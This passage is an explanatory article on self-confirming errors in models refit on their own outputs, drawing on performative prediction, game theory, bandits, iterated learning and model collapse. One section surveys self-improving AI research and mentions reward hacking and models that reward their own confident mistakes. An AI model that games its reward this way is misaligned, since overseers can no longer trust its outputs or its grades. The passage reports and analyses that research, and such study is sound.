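# Self-confirming errors in models refit on their own outputs

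## What is a self-confirming error?

A self-confirming error is a false belief that passes every check because the belief helped produce the data used to check it. It can be a person's hunch, a number in a statistical model or a tendency of a language model. Such errors arise from an ordinary routine in which somebody fits a model, uses it, collects new data that depend partly on the model, and fits again. Lenders refit their credit models on the loans they have made, video sites refit their recommenders on what visitors watched, and AI developers train new language models partly on text that older ones generated.

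This cycle is the refitting loop:

next belief = fit(data produced under the current belief)

In symbols, bₜ₊₁ = fit(D(bₜ)), where bₜ is the belief in round t and D(b) is the data that arise when belief b is in use. "Fit" is any procedure that turns data into a belief, from taking an average to training a neural network. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory of this loop for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A later survey with the same main title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the theory's fitting step as picking the model with the smallest average error on the data that the current model brought about.

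In the simplest case, a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.5. The forecaster simulates tosses on a computer, using 0.7 as the chance of heads, and takes the share of heads as the new estimate. With very many tosses that share is 0.7, so fit(D(0.7)) = 0.7 and the next round starts from the same belief. No step uses the real coin, so the estimate would stay at 0.7 whatever the coin's true probability was.

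A belief that refitting returns unchanged is a fixed point. For this forecaster 0.7 is one, and since it is also false, it is a self-confirming error. Fixed points can be true as well: a forecaster who happened to start at 0.5 would get 0.5 back and be right by luck. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a fixed point of retraining to an echo chamber, since the data that come in give no reason to change the model, even though a better model may exist. (Economists have a related idea, the self-confirming equilibrium, for players whose beliefs fit everything they get to see.)

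A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance grows. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a model in which the difference comes down to one number. A video site predicts how long visitors will watch a video, and it displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Measure watch time in minutes above or below the site's average, and suppose that the video's own quality is worth 3 minutes. Then

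next prediction = 3 + β × current prediction,

where β is the strength of the site's influence. If β is 0.5, the fixed point is 6. A prediction that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and the gap halves every round. If β is 1.5, the fixed point is −6: the site buries a good video, and the video earns precisely the dismal figure predicted for it, since 3 − 9 = −6. But this fixed point is unstable. Nudge the prediction to −5.9 and it goes to −5.85, then to −5.775, drifting further off each time. (The figures are only illustrations; Hardt's general result for this simple version is that the gap shrinks when β lies between −1 and 1.)

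The coin forecaster is on the border between the two cases. Nothing from outside enters the loop, and the multiplier is exactly 1, so a belief moved from 0.7 to 0.71 stays at 0.71. Every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, but none is stable. A wrong belief can therefore last even though nothing holds it in place, because nothing pushes it towards the truth either.

Whether anything corrects the model's error depends on where the data come from. Self-generated data are data whose content or selection depends on the current model, such as the simulated coin tosses. Outside data, such as tosses of the actual coin, don't depend on the model in either way. A lender's repayment records describe real people, but they count as self-generated if the lender's model decided who got a loan. If the lender had picked borrowers by lottery, their records would be outside data.

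In practice, most loops mix model output with real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes each round's training data as a share λ of model output and a share 1 − λ of human data. If one in every ten of the forecaster's tosses is real, λ is 0.9, and the refit moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, so 0.7 is no longer a fixed point.

### Four ways a model shapes its data

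The most direct way for a model to influence its own training data is to generate the samples, as the forecaster does. For example, suppose a travel site uses a language model to write its hotel descriptions, and a year later the model's developer trains the next version on web pages that include those descriptions. If the model tended to describe every hotel as "steps from the beach", the web now contains more evidence that hotels are steps from the beach.

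A model can also be refit on real samples that it labelled itself. Photo software that recognises faces might tag a cousin as your sister, and then learn what your sister looks like from all the photos with her tag. Unless somebody corrects the tag, the software will learn the cousin's face as part of your sister's appearance.

A model's decisions can also determine which outcomes are observed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives hiring as an example. An employer's algorithm receives data on the skills of the candidates it hired, but not of those it turned away. If it wrongly rates graduates of some college as poor workers, none of them will be hired, and next year's data will contain no graduates of that college whose work could show the error. According to the paper, there is no loop of this kind when a person's record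 enters the training data whatever the decision was, because the data set then grows over time but does not depend on the model.

Finally, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This creates a refitting loop only if the lender later uses the outcome to train or test the model. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

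These routes often occur together. A lender that refuses some applicants and charges others more both selects outcomes and changes them. Pagan and colleagues instead distinguish five kinds of loop, according to which part of a decision system the decision feeds back into. One kind affects who uses the system. Speech recognition works less well for non-native speakers, so some of them stop using it, and the developer is left with recordings from native speakers. This is also selection in the fourfold division, although the customers do the selecting in response to the model. Pagan and colleagues also find that a loop can reduce a bias as well as preserve or strengthen it, so a loop is not by itself evidence of a problem.

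### What a self-confirming error is not

Most wrong beliefs are ordinary errors that more data would correct. Suppose a second forecaster also estimates the probability of heads at 0.7, after tossing the real coin ten times and seeing seven heads. A fair coin gives that result about 12 percent of the time. A thousand more real tosses would almost certainly bring this estimate within a few hundredths of 0.5. The first forecaster can simulate a million tosses and still believe the probability is about 0.7. The extra data even do harm, because the usual 95 percent confidence interval then runs from 0.699 to 0.701, which makes the true value of 0.5 look impossible. The two forecasters start with the same belief and use the same arithmetic, and differ only in whether their tosses come from the real coin or a simulation.

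A self-confirming error is different from model collapse, though both can arise in the same loops. In model collapse, a model trained on its own output over many rounds gradually loses rare patterns, and its outputs grow more alike. This can happen even to a model that started out right. A self-confirming error can persist without changing. For example, with very many tosses per round, the forecaster keeps producing 30 percent tails indefinitely and loses no variety.

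The self-fulfilling prophecy is the concept closest to a self-confirming error and the easiest to confuse with it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term and explained it with a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is solvent, is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The belief was false at first but became true because people acted on it. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the concern that predictions can alter outcomes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes.

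Merton was mainly concerned with racial prejudice. White trade unionists justified keeping Black workers out of their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. But exclusion had left those workers with few other ways to find a job, and Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions admitted them. He wrote of a "reign of error" because whoever makes such a prediction can cite what happened as proof that it was right.

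Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines the idea more strictly, with two conditions. The belief must lead to behaviour that makes the world match it, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief merely reflected how things already were. The first condition can be tested by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs doubts that all of Merton's own cases meet this condition. If white Americans withheld schooling from Black children out of hatred and fear, and the belief that these children were inferior was a rationalisation, then changing the belief alone would have changed little.

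The same test applies to the coin. If the forecaster had believed 0.2 instead of 0.7, the simulated tosses would have been different, but the coin would have been the same. Because the coin never changes to match the belief, 0.7 remains an error however long the loop runs.

The interest-rate case is harder to classify because it involves two beliefs. The first is that the borrower will probably default at the higher rate. This may well come true, which would make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The second is that the borrower would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. This may be false, but the lender can't tell from its records because nobody offered the borrower that rate. Biggs's second condition, the misreading, is a belief of this second kind, about causes. So a self-fulfilling prophecy usually includes a self-confirming error, in which the believers are right about what happened but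 wrong about why, and take the outcome as support for their explanation.

### The "self-confirming loop" in research on self-improving AI

Recent work on AI systems that help improve themselves uses the phrase more narrowly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and puts the "self-confirming loop" first among four ways in which such systems fail. In this loop, the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) both produce the answers and grade them, so the grades tend to reflect the same mistakes as the answers. The survey bases its account of the mechanism on *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that learn from rewards they compute from their own answers. When a model is confident and right, its confidence makes the reward more accurate, but when it is confident and wrong, the mistake is rewarded,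 and stronger agreement among its answers makes the bias worse.

Chen and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit the flaws of an explicit judge, as a special case of self-confirming error, and stress that the general case "needs no adversary". They also apply the term to models that handle images, which can earn a reward for consistent answers while relying too little on the picture. Their list has separate entries for model collapse, the narrowing of a system's practice problems, and "frame lock-in", where a loop works well towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

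In the terms used above, this is mainly the case where the model supplies its own labels. Their phrase also covers errors that grow from round to round, whereas a self-confirming error in the strict sense is the point where such a loop stabilizes, if it ever does. Other papers describe much the same problem. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an "endogenous-loop failure mode", in which an agent produces its training data, its evaluator, its components and even the range of hypotheses it searches. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the loop can amplify a model's initial flaws, and that a model's preference for its own outputs grows when it trains on its own judgments.

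The size of the survey by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they sorted the papers mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, with one person making corrections. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) also records this method in its comparison of surveys. The case for the self-confirming loop depends on the handful of studies that Chen and colleagues cite for it.

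Chen and colleagues hold that a self-confirming loop is detectable from the inside, because a reward tied to confidence leaves traces in quantities that the system already tracks. This claim also needs narrowing. Such traces can show that a model is grading itself, but not whether it is wrong. If one forecaster believes a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 and another believes it is 0.7, both would log perfect agreement between belief and refit in every round, and you couldn't tell from the logs which of them was right.

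## When does a wrong belief survive any amount of refitting?

The coin forecaster keeps a wrong belief because it is never refit on a real toss. But a wrong belief can also last when every observation is real and accurate. Suppose a shop can sell a product at price A, which earns 5 a day, or price B, which earns 8, but the seller believes that B earns only 3. The seller therefore charges A every day, expecting 5 and getting 5. Refitting on these records changes nothing, because they contain no information about B.

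The seller is in a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give two conditions for this, which date back to their 1993 work. Each player's strategy must be the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct at every point that play reaches. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about the points that play never reaches. The seller meets only the weaker standard, because he is right about A but wrong about B. Two sellers with identical shops could disagree forever, one charging A and the other B, as long as neither saw the other's books.

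### Why no contrary evidence arrives

Fudenberg and Levine call an objectively false belief a "superstition" and focus mainly on superstitions about actions that nobody takes. One of their examples has the same structure as the shop. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and citizens then decide whether to invest. Under high redistribution, investing doesn't pay, so nobody invests, and the government's payoff, which counts both income and fairness, is 1.5. Under low redistribution, people would invest and the payoff would be 2, but the government believes that they wouldn't invest and that the payoff would be 1. It therefore keeps redistribution high, gets the 1.5 it expected, and never learns how people would respond to low redistribution.

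A wrong belief that makes a bad option look good doesn't last as long, because acting on it produces evidence against it. For example, suppose a dictator takes a quarter of the peasants' corn in peacetime and all of it in wartime. An econometrician studies the records, finds that high taxes bring in 4 units and low taxes 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasants stop planting, and revenue falls to zero, which shows that the econometrician was wrong. This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Similarly, the seller's error about B lasts only if it keeps the seller from charging B. A seller who thought that B earned 12 would charge it, earn 8 and correct the mistake.

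Occasional trials of the alternative may not expose the error. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition, so competition is better. Now and then one government refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists therefore see a welfare of 0 without a monopoly, and of 3 or 6 with one. These trials of competition are misleading because only one country tries it at a time. If neither country offered a monopoly, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country would get 4.

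Fudenberg and Levine doubt that a self-confirming equilibrium explains why prices are slow to change. The economist Frank Hahn had suggested that firms may leave their prices alone because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. But firms and their rivals make small price changes all the time, and inflation alters the real price even when the price tag stays the same, so a firm should at least discover whether a slightly different price would earn more.

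Laboratory games give some idea of how much money people lose because of untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine separate the losses that players knowingly accept, such as by turning down a low offer, from those they could discover only by trying something else. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. The subjects typically played only about ten rounds, though, so some of the proposers' mistakes might have disappeared with more practice.

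### Decoys

Whether the seller can get stuck depends on what else the seller knows. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for getting stuck in a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among actions that each pay a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. The chooser sees the reward only for the action taken, and starts with a list of candidates, one of which is true. Each candidate assigns an average reward to every action. The greedy algorithm never experiments on purpose. In each round, it finds the candidate that best fits the rewards so far, by least squares, and takes the action with the highest average reward according to that candidate.

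Write f*(a) for the true average reward of action a, and a* for the action that is really best. A candidate f is a decoy if its own best action, d, satisfies

f(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*).

In the shop, the belief "A earns 5 and B earns 3" is a decoy. The best action under that belief is A, which really earns 5, and 5 is less than 8.

A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior action, the list of candidates and the action's exact average reward are enough to show that it is inferior. This is the same as having no decoys. If the average reward of an inferior action A leaves open the possibility that A is best, then the list contains a decoy, which is a candidate that gives A that same average and ranks it first.

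Slivkins and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many candidates and actions, the greedy algorithm succeeds from any starting data if and only if the truth has no decoy among the candidates. Success means that the average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. If there is a decoy, then for some starting data the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

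To see why the algorithm succeeds without decoys, suppose it keeps taking some inferior action. The average reward from that action approaches its true value. Because the list of candidates is finite, there is a smallest gap between the true value and any wrong value a candidate assigns to it, so enough repetitions single out the true value. But least squares fits all the actions together, so a candidate that is wrong about this action might make up for it by fitting the others well. The proof rules this out by showing that the total misfit of the true candidate stays small, while the misfit of any candidate that is wrong about this action grows with every repetition. Eventually the algorithm uses only candidates that are right about the action, and since none of them is a decoy, they all recommend a different action.

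For the other direction, suppose there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one trial of each action. The algorithm gets stuck if the trials of actions other than the decoy's happen to give rewards close to the decoy's values, and the running average for the decoy's action always stays close to the true value. The decoy then fits best in every round, so the algorithm always takes the decoy's action and never gets new data about the others. These two events each have positive probability and are independent because they involve different actions, so they have a positive probability of occurring together.

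The probability of getting trapped can be very small. The lower bound that Slivkins and colleagues prove falls exponentially as the number of actions grows or as the decoy becomes harder to tell apart from other candidates. In the shop example, suppose daily earnings at each price follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the seller tries each price for a day, then always charges whichever has the higher average so far. On about one day in 160, price B brings in 3 or less. After such a day, the average for A stays above that figure forever with a probability of at least 0.8. So at least one seller in about 200 permanently loses 3 a day on average, although most sellers settle on B and lose very little. The expected loss still grows without limit because it includes the trapped sellers.

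Now suppose the seller knows that the daily earnings at the two prices add up to 13. Earning 5 at A then implies that B earns 8, which rules out "5 and 3", so the seller switches to B without experimenting. Knowing other people's motives can have the same effect. As Fudenberg and Levine point out, an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out how the investor would respond if neither country offered a monopoly.

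A looser link doesn't help. If the seller knows only that earnings at the two prices differ by at most 4, earnings of 5 and 3 are still possible. Any limit that allows the true earnings, 5 and 8, also allows 5 and 3.

Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist for almost all versions of several standard bandit problems, including ones where rewards are linear or change smoothly from one action to the next. Decoys can disappear when circumstances vary, as when a shop sees something about each customer before setting a price. If rewards depend linearly on what the shop sees, and customers are varied enough, there are no decoys, because even a poor pricing rule produces enough information to work out the whole relationship. The greedy algorithm succeeds in such cases, but so would any algorithm that avoids actions its data have already shown to be inferior.

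### When the truth is not among the candidates

The theorem assumes that the truth is on the list. Suppose instead that the seller is wrongly certain that the two prices' earnings add up to 9. After a day at A, the seller concludes that B earns 4, and more days at A only make the seller more certain of this. The assumed link between the prices, which corrected the seller's belief before, now causes the error. The seller's model is misspecified, meaning that no belief the seller will consider matches the truth.

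Even outside data can't correct such a model fully. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that a learner who updates by Bayes' rule, but whose candidates are all wrong, ends up believing the candidate closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution q and a candidate qθ, it is

KL(q‖qθ) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / qθ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. For each outcome, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the truth than under the candidate, then average these values, weighting each outcome by how often it really occurs. The result is the average amount of evidence that one observation provides against the candidate and in favour of the truth. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

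Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner who considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences of these values from the truth are about 0.14, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.51. The learner settles on 0.6, which has the smallest divergence, and more flips don't correct the error. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well, so the learner never settles and keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

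When the learner also acts, its actions affect the data and therefore which candidate is closest to the data. For this case, Esponda and Pouzo proposed the Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016, which consists of a pattern of actions and a belief. Every action in the pattern must be the best one given the belief, and the belief may include only candidates with the smallest divergence from the data that the pattern produces. Such a belief is a fixed point of the refitting loop if fitting means choosing the candidate with the smallest divergence. A self-confirming equilibrium requires the learner to be right about everything it observes, whereas a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only that no available candidate fits the data better.

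A learner can stay wrong even about things it observes repeatedly. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines less steep than the true one. After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, which would earn 100. The monopolist raises the price and sells only 2 units. After a long time at the high price, the best-fitting lines predict earnings between 54 and 60 at the low price, so the monopolist lowers it again.

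Neither price is an equilibrium on its own. In the long run, the monopolist charges 10 about one time in 36 and settles on a line that predicts nearly 7 sales at that price, although the real average is 2. The monopolist keeps seeing data that contradict this line, but they are a small part of the record, and every other line the monopolist will consider fits the whole record worse.

### Learning that makes the belief worse

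So far the learners have mostly failed to correct a mistake. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study someone who starts with a correct estimate and learns a wrong one. Their agent is certain of having more ability than is really the case, and uses results to learn about something else, such as the talent of a team. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a manager's results follow the rule

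output = manager's ability + team's talent − penalty.

The penalty is half a point for every point of mismatch between the manager's supervision and the team's talent. The manager sees the total output but not the penalty. The manager's ability and the team's talent are both actually 0, which is average, but the manager is certain that their own ability is 3.

At first the manager correctly judges the team to be average and supervises it in the right way, expecting an output of 3, but the output is 0. The manager doesn't doubt their own ability, so they conclude that the team is worse than it seemed. A talent of −2 would explain the result, because supervising a team that weak as if it were average would incur a penalty of 1, and 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. So the manager tightens supervision to suit a team of −2. Because the team is actually average, this lowers output to −1, when the manager expected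 1. Now only a talent of about −3.3 can explain the output, and the manager tightens supervision further.

The estimates continue to −4.2 and −4.8 and approach −6, assuming the manager keeps each new style for much longer than the last, so that recent results dominate. At −6 the manager expects 3 − 6 = −3. The mismatch is 6 points, the penalty is 3, and the team produces exactly −3, so the manager has no reason to change anything.

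If the manager had been unable to change the supervision, the estimate would have stopped at −2 and output would have stayed at 0. Adjusting the supervision after each estimate made the next estimate worse. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of problems, for example when the best action depends on the external factor but hardly at all on the person's own ability. They also prove that higher stakes make the outcome worse. With a penalty of 0.8 per point of mismatch, the manager's estimate ends at −15 and output at −12.

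Underconfidence does far less damage. A manager who was certain that their own ability was −3 would at first see higher output than expected and overrate the team. They would then supervise the team too loosely, which would lower output and bring their estimate of the team back down. The estimate would end at 2, and the manager would lose 1 point of output.

Heidhues and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the overconfident manager's belief converges to the wrong value with probability 1, whereas the seller in the two-price example gets trapped only after an unlucky start. They also show that the gaps between expected and actual output then look like ordinary noise, so checking their distribution would not expose the mistake. The false belief is harmless if the right action depends only on the sum of ability and talent, because the manager's two errors then cancel out and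 the action is correct. On how often the damaging version occurs, they offer what they call casual evidence, such as a pattern described by management writers in which a boss reacts to disappointing work with closer control, the employee loses motivation, and the work gets worse.

### Which wrong beliefs the loop can reach

If a learner's actions settle on a single choice, that choice must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria are never the end point. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a lasting choice must be a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, which means that if several explanations fit the results equally well, the choice is optimal under each of them. In the example of the fair coin with candidates 0.25 and 0.75, the belief keeps swinging between the two, so a learner will eventually abandon an action that is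 optimal under only one of them. The stricter condition changes nothing for the seller at price A, because A earns 5 under all the best-fitting beliefs.

An equilibrium is also stable if its action is the only optimal one under every belief made up of best-fitting candidates. A learner who starts close enough to those beliefs settles on the action with a probability as near to 1 as you like. Taking the action produces data that keep the learner's belief where that action is best.

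Fudenberg and colleagues identify two settings in which the learner can end up, with positive probability, at such an equilibrium from any initial belief that rules out none of the candidates. In the first, the learner thinks that actions have no effect on outcomes. In the second, the learner thinks that the results of one action reveal nothing about the others, and cares enough about the future to experiment. A patient seller who treats the two prices as unrelated fits the second setting. Even if this seller starts out optimistic about B, a run of bad days at B may make further trials seem not worthwhile, and the seller then stays with A. The result doesn't extend to every problem, and the paper includes an example where a problem's only equilibrium can't be reached from some starting beliefs.

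The truth can be an unstable fixed point. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who wants to know whether her ability is low or high, for example 0.4 or 0.6. In each period she chooses an effort level, and the probability of good news is effort × ability + a base rate. The true base rate is 0.11, but she thinks it is 0.10. Suppose her ability is low and she is almost sure of it. She sees little point in testing herself further, so her effort is only 0.04, and good news arrives with probability 0.126. She expects 0.116 if her ability is low and 0.124 if it is high. The data therefore favour high ability, and her belief moves away from the truth.

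When the worker is almost sure that her ability is high, her effort is low again and she still takes the surplus of good news as evidence of high ability, so the false belief is stable. Frick, Iijima and Ishii, whose work Esponda and Pouzo review, extend this result to more than two levels of ability. The worker ends up believing that her ability is at the highest level, whatever it really is, even if her error about the base rate is tiny.

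## What happens when a model is refit on its own samples?

The coin forecaster's belief stays at 0.7 with a very large number of simulated tosses, but changes by chance with a limited number. Suppose the forecaster simulates n tosses each round and takes the share of heads as its new belief. If the current belief is p, the share of heads is also p on average, so the belief averaged over all possible outcomes is still 0.7 after any number of rounds. In a single run, though, ten tosses at 0.7 might give eight heads. The next ten tosses would then be simulated at 0.8, and the belief would have no tendency to return to 0.7.

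The wandering stops only at 0 or 1, because a forecaster who is certain of heads simulates nothing but heads. To see that every run gets there, follow the quantity p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. The share of heads in n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its square is p² + p(1 − p)/n on average. Writing p′ for the next belief and E for the average over possible tosses,

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = (1 − 1/n) × p(1 − p).

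The expected value is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With ten tosses a round, it falls from 0.21 to 0.07 in ten rounds. With 1,000 tosses, it takes about 690 rounds to halve. Because the expected value tends to zero, the belief ends at 0 or 1. The average belief has to stay at 0.7, so the belief ends at 1 with probability 0.7 and at 0 with probability 0.3. Xie and Hu give the general version, in which a loop that uses only model output ends on a single outcome, and the chance of ending on any particular outcome is the probability the model initially assigned it.

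The starting error therefore remains only in the average across many forecasters. Of 1,000 such forecasters, about 700 would end up certain of heads and 300 certain of tails. A forecaster who started from the correct value of 0.5 would also end up certain and wrong. More tosses per round would delay this but wouldn't change the odds of ending up at heads or tails.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", had it write 10,000 more, trained a new model on those alone, and repeated the process. When all the original expressions were true, the share of true ones fell by about a fifth in the first round and then climbed until nearly every expression was true. When all the originals were false, the share of false ones followed the same pattern. Of five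 runs that started from an equal mixture, two had moved towards true expressions after ten rounds, one had moved towards false ones, and two were still balanced.

Briesch and colleagues count true expressions as correct and conclude from their main experiments that the loop can make a model more accurate. The runs that began with false expressions suggest a simpler reading, that the loop strengthened whatever most of the first data had in common. Their sampling also favoured the majority, because they used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely symbols even likelier, whereas the coin forecaster samples at exactly the believed probability.

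### Learners that share a bias

The coin forecaster bases its estimate only on the simulated tosses. A learner that finds some explanations more plausible than others applies that preference in every round, and the resulting bias can replace the loop's initial error. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, using a model of how languages pass from one generation to the next. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers which language produced them, and then produces sentences for the next learner.

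All the learners start with the same prior, P(h), which is the probability they give to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, they use Bayes' rule to get the posterior,

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d).

Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random, with its posterior probability, and generates new data from it. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds h is exactly P(h). The data that this learner produces then have probability P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability

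Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data sets. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the data sets under h add up to 1. So the prior is a fixed point, though here the thing that stays fixed is a set of probabilities over hypotheses, while individual learners keep changing their minds. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't move in a rigid cycle, a standard theorem guarantees that it converges to this fixed point from every start.

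For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, and every forecaster in a chain considers only 0.2 and 0.8, with a prior of 0.75 on 0.8. The first forecaster holds the true belief, and each forecaster passes on a single simulated toss. The next one picks 0.8 with probability 0.92 after heads and 0.43 after tails. In each round, the belief therefore switches from 0.2 to 0.8 with probability 0.53, and from 0.8 to 0.2 with probability 0.18. The chance that the belief is false is 0.53 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.73 after three, and it approaches 0.75. If the first forecaster had held the false belief, the chance would have fallen toward the same 0.75.

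Passing on more data changes how fast the chain converges but not its limit. With ten tosses per round, a chain at 0.2 moves to 0.8 in about 4 percent of rounds, and the gap between the probability of being at 0.8 and its limit of 0.75 halves about every 12 rounds.

The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. With one toss, the forecasters pick 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, so the prior has no effect and the chain spends half its time at each belief. With ten tosses, the prior breaks the tie when five are heads, and the chain spends about 84 percent of its time at 0.8. With one toss and a prior of 0.85 on 0.8, the forecasters pick 0.8 even after tails, so the chain never leaves it. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome in general depends on both the prior and how much information learners pass on, so a mild bias can disappear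 or become a certainty.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain can also keep its starting hypothesis, with a probability as close to 1 as you like, if the sample size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the round number. The risk that a sample misleads the next learner falls exponentially with sample size, so this growth keeps the total risk over all rounds below a chosen limit. With a fixed sample size, the total keeps rising. The proof doesn't need the starting hypothesis to be true, so growing samples would preserve a starting error too.

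Experiments with people support the theory. In Kalish (2007), people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged to the learners' biases. Chazelle and Wang describe one such chain in which the points were first scattered around a descending line and, nine rounds later, lay around an ascending one.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran a coin-flip version of this loop on GPT-4 without retraining it. They gave it the results of ten flips, asked it to estimate the probability of heads, and used its answer to simulate the next ten flips. The chains of estimates started from probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and after 12 rounds most estimates were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior about coins. But a forecaster with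 no prior opinion who just reported the share of heads would produce much the same pattern through random drift, because with ten flips a round, the expected value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimate, falls by 72 percent over 12 rounds.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on model-written text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The fresh copy represents a new learner with the same prior. Verbs became more regular in English, German and Turkish. In English, irregular forms declined by 43 percent. Rare ones such as "wrung" had been replaced by forms like "wringed" by the third generation, while the common "went" mostly survived.

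To see whether the starting data mattered, Guo and colleagues also began some chains with artificial text that was as regular as they could make it. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. When the LLaMA-2 chain began with ordinary text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. When it began with artificial text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. They see the similar final scores as a sign that both chains were converging to the model's prior. That is plausible, but the first chain's score was still falling quickly, from 0.38 in generation 7 to 0.31 in generation 10, so the scores may not have been near the values they would converge to. Guo and colleagues claim only a structural correspondence with the theory, because it is still unknown when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

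### Model collapse

Sampling drift also helps explain why rare patterns disappear in model collapse. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. The probability that the phrase is missing from this sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, a model that learns only from the sample cannot recover it. A phrase that makes up one in ten outputs is practically certain to appear. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in their chains. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original diversity, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter.

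Whether a claim survives refitting depends on how common it was in the original data, not on whether it was true. A rare mistake will probably disappear, along with many rare facts, but a common mistake has a good chance of replacing the truth.

Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known account of model collapse in 2024. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026), Shumailov's group proved for some simple models that training only on the previous model's output inevitably leads to collapse, and found severe degradation in experiments. Xie and Hu list three kinds of error that build up from round to round. One comes from finite samples, as with the coin. The others arise when a model can't represent the data exactly, or when training fails to find the best fit. Larger samples reduce the first kind but don't remove the other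 two.

### Replacing, accumulating and adding real data

So far each round's data have replaced the last. Suppose instead that the forecaster keeps every toss, beginning with a batch of n in which 70 percent are heads, and adds n simulated tosses each round. If the record already holds k batches, a new one moves the average by only 1/(k + 1) of the gap between the new share of heads and the old average. The variance it adds is therefore

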